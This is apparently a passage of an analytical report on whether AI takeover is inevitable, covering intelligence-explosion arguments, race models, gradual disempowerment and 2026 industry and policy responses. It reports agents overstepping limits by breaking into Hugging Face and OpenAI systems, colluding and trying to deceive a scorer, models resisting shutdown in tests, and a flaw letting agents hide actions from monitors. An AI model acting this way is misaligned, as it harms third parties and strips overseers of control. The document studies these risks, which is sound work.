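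Inequality also changes the lawful option. If AI systems did nearly all the useful work, they might acquire nearly everything without breaking a law. They would then have little reason to fight, but people would also lose most of their bargaining power. Barnett thinks such a peaceful transfer would not be very bad in itself, since he expects the AI systems' civilisation to be as rich as ours. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a third participant, answers that it could still end in catastrophe for humans. He imagines AI systems that gain power peacefully, conclude that humans use too many resources, and reduce people's rights and then their numbers by legitimate means, until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve. Barnett largely agrees, and says people should try to shape the future for the better.

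How bad a peaceful transfer would be depends partly on one's values. A lawful transfer of control still counts as a takeover if it lasts and happens against human wishes. Barnett gives good reasons to doubt that AI systems would start a war while people could still put up a serious fight, but they are much weaker reasons to think that people would keep control.

### Whether capability could jump

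The balance between people and AI systems might change very fast, or slowly enough to give people time to respond. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis relies on assumptions about growth that lack enough support, and that the leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Bostrom, don't overcome the case for scepticism.

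An AI system could keep improving itself without ever becoming much more capable. If it improves by 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, it will never be more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. To predict an explosion in capability, one has to assume that the system gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

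The most prominent recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The co-authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

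Chan and colleagues argue that if AI could do AI research, the field might gain the equivalent of millions more workers, because developers can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. The added workers would then help to build better successors. Chan and colleagues point to signs that this has begun. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 per cent five months earlier. Chan and colleagues think the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, but they acknowledge, as InfoCom reports, that these obstacles or a shortage of hardware could stop an explosion or prevent it from starting.

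*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), also from that month, tries to measure the feedback. It defines algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay the same, progress sustains its own acceleration when a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 per cent.

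Past discoveries that raise efficiency may directly make new ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.4 per cent to the rate of discovery directly and 0.3 per cent through more capable AI. The total, 0.7, is below 1, so growth gradually slows. If better AI raised the second figure to 0.8, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, and growth has continued only because people kept increasing research effort.

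To apply this to current AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. They estimate the return to research effort at about 1. They estimate the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They have almost no direct evidence for the third quantity, the response of research effort to AI capability. The product has to exceed 1, so the third quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point gain on the index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

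The actual gain in productivity has probably been lower than 15 per cent per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

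Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they believe each new point now adds more to research than earlier ones did. Their calculation is good evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration was already under way, but weak evidence about the next few years. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works. New data may therefore not settle their dispute, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

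Some forecasters are more confident. The AI Futures Project expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). This is a forecast, so it doesn't show that the feedback has crossed the threshold.

An acceleration in AI progress might also be too narrow for a takeover. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems are more likely, in the near term, to advance rapidly in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, while progressing slowly in messier ones. Overcoming human resistance would involve much messy work, such as keeping physical equipment running and dealing with governments. Narrow progress could still lead to broader abilities, for example if a system discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

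Slow progress could eventually produce the same inequality as a sudden jump in capability, so a takeover doesn't strictly require a jump. A jump matters mainly because it would leave people less time to add safeguards and might put one system far ahead of all the others. Other AI systems would then be less likely to restrain it, and the argument that it would do better by trading than by taking over would be weaker.

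### What current measurements leave out

A well-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its current tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the true figure might be much higher. But a system that completes two days' work half the time could not yet carry out a plan lasting years, and benchmark tasks don't usually include people trying to stop the system.

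Tests of how well models do AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to work on, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. In a comparison of choices about the next step in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. These results suggest real skill at parts of the job, but Cunningham and colleagues note that benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise when training an actual model, and developers have published little about how their systems perform on those problems.

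Tests on simulated networks come closer to conflict. GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulation show that a model can get into computers it has no permission to enter. Keeping control of real computers after their owners have noticed would be much harder than controlling some in a simulation, and controlling the owners would be harder still.

### Breaches at Anthropic and UK AISI

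In 2026, agents from several developers broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The models were trying to complete hacking exercises, so they appear to have overreached in an assigned task, and faulty containment let them reach real victims. The setup is hard to blame alone, because Anthropic admitted that it had found severe misalignment, and an agent that stopped when it realised a target was real would not have needed containment.

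UK AISI had a similar incident in its own cyber testing, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. About 8 per cent of runs were affected, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 15 per cent. The affected runs averaged nearly two unsanctioned actions each, so an agent that had taken one may have been more likely to take another. As with Anthropic's breaches, this is evidence of overreach, but the institute judged that the agent was pursuing its assigned objective, so there is little sign of any aim beyond the task.

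### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of text that proves it got in. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

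About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible exercises and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without breaking into the programs. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR concluded that this, more than a wish to steal solutions, was the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

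METR had AI systems classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The classifiers found that 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 to get shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 to help the other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

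The agents sought power in Carlsmith's loose sense, since they gathered access and credentials useful for many purposes. Some also acquired administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR isn't sure what they did with it. But in almost every case, they wrote that their purpose was to get a passing score. The incident is therefore a real example of instrumental convergence, because the pursuit of a trivial goal led to a serious intrusion. METR found nothing to suggest that the agents were pursuing lasting control over anyone.

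It was also overreach, and METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the message manipulative. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, so in Carlsmith's framework their inhibitions were weak. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

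All of this was possible because the system through which the agents installed software did not keep their activity separate. Better isolation would probably have prevented the collaboration, but it would not have changed the agents' willingness to collaborate once they could, which is more worrying than the containment failure.

Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing or end their run for good, because the results would help the others. This doesn't fit the picture, found in older arguments about takeover, of an agent that protects itself at all costs, although several of the volunteers thought they had already failed. Andrew had replied to Warwick that loyal machines would help people against a rebellious group, but these agents were loyal to one another. Over 90 per cent of those that had been on the message board for some hours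 before the attack quickly joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models from one developer, working on similar exercises, so a more varied population might behave differently. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained the agents to cooperate with one another in certain cases.

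METR's conclusions are unusually uncertain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors in its work, found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions to investigate. These did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

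Human resistance to the agents had mixed results. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, two days after the attack began, and they could not keep what they had gained there. METR's analysis of the transcripts supports this date. But according to OpenAI, agents kept breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster of its computers. These systems were far from able to take over the world, and an attentive company could shut them out, but OpenAI also said that its agents had been communicating on unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

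## Incentives and the conduct of institutions

Better isolation at OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Someone can accept that such dangers are avoidable and still expect a takeover because they think companies and governments won't take the available precautions. Yudkowsky's near-unconditional pessimism depends on a claim like this. Carlsmith's fourth premise depends on the weaker claim that developers will deploy some systems that turn out to seek power.

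Theoretical models can show that developers have reason to hurry or to hand decisions to machines. Developers' conduct shows whether they give in to those pressures, and by December 2026 there was a substantial record of it.

### A race to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to hurry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

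Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing any level below s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth almost s − 0.2 to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore overtakes if s × e is more than 0.2, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is 0.2/e. When e is 0.4, that level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When e is 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. When e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

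With e at 0.4, the race leaves both teams worse off, but the leader can't count on its rival to hold back. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the result would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.6 to its rival, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 in the race.

Extra rivals make this worse. When the teams know one another's capabilities, a larger field usually means that the second-best team is closer behind. When they don't know any team's capability, including their own, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals. The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is 1 and each capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

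| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger. Lower enmity greatly reduces the danger. With two teams and enmity (e) at 0.5, the figures in the first row fall to zero and about 42 per cent. The danger also falls if capability varies more between teams, because leads are then larger and leave more room for precautions.

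These numbers come from extreme assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, with no regulator, no enforceable agreement and no near misses to learn from. It does identify conditions that make carelessness tempting, and at least one of them, a small gap between competitors, holds today. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

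In the model, safety is also only ever a competitive disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it can be an advantage. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so having other companies copy them does little to make up for a faster race. Companies could copy each other's safety practices even as the race speeds up. But recruitment gives them a much weaker reason to adopt a precaution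 that no rival has taken and that would lose them the lead than to match a rival's visible practices.

### Why markets might favour agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies would not stop at building tools, meaning systems that give advice and leave the decisions to people. One reason he gave is that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a trading firm whose software waits for approval will lose to one whose software trades by itself.

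Gwern's other reason is that agents can become more capable than tools. A system that decides which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power will learn faster than one that only receives what people give it. Developers who want the best tool will therefore be tempted to turn it into an agent. If he is right, a safe design such as Bengio's Scientist AI has to work technically and also survive competition from less restricted systems.

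The market has since moved in the direction Gwern predicted, and companies now sell agents that write and run software for hours. But customers want agents that complete assigned tasks, which is different from wanting agents with long-term aims of their own. Customers also have reason to pay for supervision when a mistake would cost more than the supervisor. His argument supports Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives to build planning systems, much better than it supports the claim that those systems will be misaligned.

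Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to supply that further claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread, even without genes or sex. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, base new models on old ones, and copy those that do well. Hendrycks argues that competition will reward companies that give AI systems more autonomy and fewer restrictions, and that selection will then favor systems that are good at spreading, including by deceiving people or making themselves hard to remove. He calls such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, which doesn't depend on their having feelings.

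An essay published by Human Progress compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals. Its author had earlier written a reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich. The essay argues that human designers decide which systems "reproduce" and select for friendliness and obedience, much as people turned wolves into spaniels by choosing which animals to breed. It concedes that this would change if AI systems competed without human supervision, or if they escaped and copied themselves as feral animals do. For this reason, it suggests that governments should probably ban self-replicating AI.

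The comparison refutes the idea that selection in itself favours selfishness, but it offers less reassurance about selection by companies in a hurry. Breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the traits they want. Some popular dog breeds, for example, struggle to breathe. The essay's example of a trait that designers have selected in AI is obsequiousness, which arises because people reward answers they like. Designers also can't select against a fault they don't notice. The essay's claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to being shut down is hard to reconcile with Palisade's experiments, in which three leading models usually resisted shutdown until the researchers changed the instructions.

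### Losing control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. It reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, desert or refuse orders. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

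Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company replaces its managers because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its civil service because the results are better. The effects then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on human labour can lobby for laws that favour automated production, and a state that collects its revenue from those companies needs its citizens' consent less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the people they govern. The AI systems may follow their instructions faithfully throughout, but those instructions increasingly come from institutions that people no longer control.

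This argument avoids the dispute over whether training produces hidden goals, but it depends on other assumptions. People would still have votes, property rights and armies while the change was under way, and they could use them to tax automated firms or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that people won't do this in time, either because they don't see the danger or because any country that held back would fall behind. The process might also end with a small group of owners in charge of obedient machines, which would disempower most of humanity without being an AI takeover.

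Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting organisations to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, with adoption slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

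Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people need to be as intelligent as a system to control it. Organisations already use audits, restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to limit what powerful machines and people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of oversight. They don't accept that competition must always erode safety, and point to self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise abandoned their robotaxi projects after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

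Slow adoption would not by itself reverse the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would give institutions time to respond. It offers less protection against a failure inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased research model, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting it. Car companies learn from crashes that harm a few people at a time, but the AI industry couldn't learn in the same way if the first serious failure of an advanced AI were irreversible.

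### Small risks repeated for ever

Even if people avoid a takeover this year, they'll have to avoid it again next year, so it can seem that any repeated risk, however small, must eventually lead to a takeover.

If the risk is 1 per cent every year, the chance of escaping for 100 years is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. After 500 years it is under 1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But suppose that the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year. The chance of escaping for ever is then

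0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × …

which never falls below about 98 per cent. In both cases there is some risk every year, but the outcomes are completely different.

If the risk in year t is p<sub>t</sub>, and the risks are independent and always below 1, the chance of escaping for T years is (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>T</sub>). As T grows, this tends to zero if and only if the sum p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> + … grows without limit. When the risks are small, the chance of escape is roughly exp(−sum). A constant risk of 1 per cent adds 0.01 to the sum every year, so the chance of escape tends to zero. Risks that start at 1 per cent and halve each year add up to only 0.02, so the chance of escape stays at about exp(−0.02), or 0.98.

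The risk doesn't have to halve each year for permanent escape to be likely. If it starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance of permanent escape is still about 82 per cent. The starting risk matters too. If it is 20 per cent and halves every year, the chance is only about 65 per cent. If the risk declines too slowly, a takeover is eventually certain. This would happen if the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, because the yearly risks add up without limit. Even then, the chance of escaping for a million years would be about 87 per cent.

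Real risks are unlikely to be independent from year to year. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI is easy to control and the risk is zero, and a 50 per cent chance that it is hard to control and the risk is 2 per cent a year. The risk in the first year is 1 per cent, as in the first example, but the chance that a takeover never happens is 50 per cent, because in half the cases there was never any danger. A century without a takeover would be evidence that control is easy, and would reduce our estimate of the next year's risk to about 0.2 per cent. The rule above still works when risks are not independent if each p<sub>t</sub> means the risk in year t given that no takeover has happened before then.

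A lucky escape may also raise the risk of a later failure, because a company that gets away with carelessness may become more careless. When developers share methods, the effect on risk is mixed. If ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. If shared methods mean they would all fail together, the chance is only 1 per cent, but then none of them would have a reliable system left to help contain the others.

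Anyone who says that takeover is eventually certain because the risk never reaches zero is therefore assuming that institutions never learn fast enough to keep its sum over time finite. Institutions might learn to build safer systems or contain failures. They might also agree to stop building dangerous systems, which would reduce the later terms to zero. The assumption could still be true, especially if capabilities grow so quickly that the risk rises despite better safeguards. Amodei compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But a claim that institutions are slow needs evidence of how they behave, which the arithmetic doesn't provide.

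### Checkpoints

People who expect prevention to succeed often point to the many chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would want to keep those people alive until the entire economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers.

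Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

- building a superintelligence at all;
- giving up control of the resources it needs;
- automating the whole economy;
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

The argument is that people can intervene at each of these points and so can prevent the catastrophe.

They think the last four checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Like the classic argument as Carlsmith describes it, this reply assumes a system so capable that people can't effectively resist it. The later checkpoints could still matter against a less capable system. Hugging Face, for example, noticed its attackers and cut them off. But Schmidt's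 confidence that people would notice looks misplaced, because OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and the company identified them as the likely attackers only in July.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint the most promising, but using it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to cooperate in stopping everyone from building it. They doubt that people will recognise the danger, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers understand little about how their models work. They also doubt that people will cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues infer that laboratories which wouldn't pause when the profits were small are unlikely to act responsibly when much more is at stake.

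AI companies' refusal to pause in 2023 doesn't settle what they would do after a serious incident, because the evidence of danger was much weaker then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has an obvious interest in defending his company's earlier choices, but the point is reasonable. Later incidents increase the pressure to stop, although later profits also make it more tempting to continue.

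Even with better evidence, the checkpoints argument would still show only that people *can* prevent a takeover. That is enough to refute the claim that takeover will happen whatever anyone does, but it doesn't show that people will use their chances. Gradual disempowerment might have no recognisable checkpoint, since thousands of ordinary business decisions could add up to an almost fully automated economy.

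### What the companies did in 2026

Carlsmith's argument requires only some developers to release dangerous systems, so one company's restraint can't refute it. The claim that takeover is inevitable under any conditions rests on the much stronger assumption that institutions will fail to hold back however clear the danger becomes.

In early 2026, the companies behaved much as the race model predicts. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the race model, in which only a team with a comfortable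 lead can be careful and still expect to win.

By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is good evidence for the incentive premise, since it comes from people who experience the pressure. Their request for government support also shows that they don't regard the outcome as fixed.

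The attack on Hugging Face made the companies more willing to slow down. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei cited the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

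After one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, blocked their internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

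These decisions contradict the strong claim that competition always outweighs caution. OpenAI gave up training time and a flagship product while its rivals were close behind, and no law forced it to. The decisions are weaker evidence that companies will do enough. OpenAI acted after its systems had escaped their limits, decided for itself when to resume, and did so within two weeks of the incident. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

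On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety. The company also introduced an experimental rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new model for research into making the next one more capable.

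Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products on time, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its newly listed shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though the blog acknowledges that a share-index change may have caused some of that rise. The blog also says the company probably did move something, because by its account the share prospectus had already mentioned a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but how much Anthropic gave up is uncertain, and a pause that sacrifices nothing is little evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

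Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. One would expect this from a company that would accept more restraint if its rivals had to as well. It suggests that competitive pressure is strong but that a common rule could relieve it.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Mowshowitz considers this an excellent commitment but says the companies haven't provided the full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

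In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to ask whether superintelligence has to come at all, not only how to build it safely. As Common Dreams reports, the statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Executives who call for restraint show that they recognise the danger, one of the two things Swoboda and colleagues doubted, but they haven't yet shown that they can cooperate to avoid it.

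### Voluntary accords and binding laws

In the United States, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. A draft executive order of May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review the most advanced models. PPC Land (2026) reports that President Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, and that the version he signed in June allowed 30 days. The review is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that when Trump cancelled the original signing, he said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". His reasoning applies the race model to countries and directly supports the institutional premise, though this is a single event.

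The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to adopt internal controls and independent audits, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a framework for self-regulation. The first deadlines came in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Specific dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the accord includes no legal penalty for breaking one.

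Some laws do constrain AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These laws contradict the claim that governments can't regulate AI while it is profitable. They require companies to manage and disclose risks, but none forbids building a superintelligence.

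Companies can also comply with regulation without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions, and he worries that less scrupulous companies could easily game any required risk report. Governments have also moved to delay or limit regulation. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI.

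One stronger proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place. In November Sanders was still urging the incoming Democratic majority to pass such a ban. Amodei opposes a pause. In the second of his essays on pacing, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

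An American law couldn't bind those states, so any lasting restraint also depends on agreement between countries. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take precautions without waiting for China, and has other ways to slow China down. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side recognise a danger but doesn't limit what either side builds.

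## Expert estimates and what certainty would require

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so any probability of a future one is a judgement. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who quote a figure may also mean different things by it, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. But anyone who calls takeover inevitable is claiming a probability at or very near 100 per cent, which would require near certainty about every step of the argument.

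### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
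| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His original estimate, published in April 2021, was therefore about 5 per cent by 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

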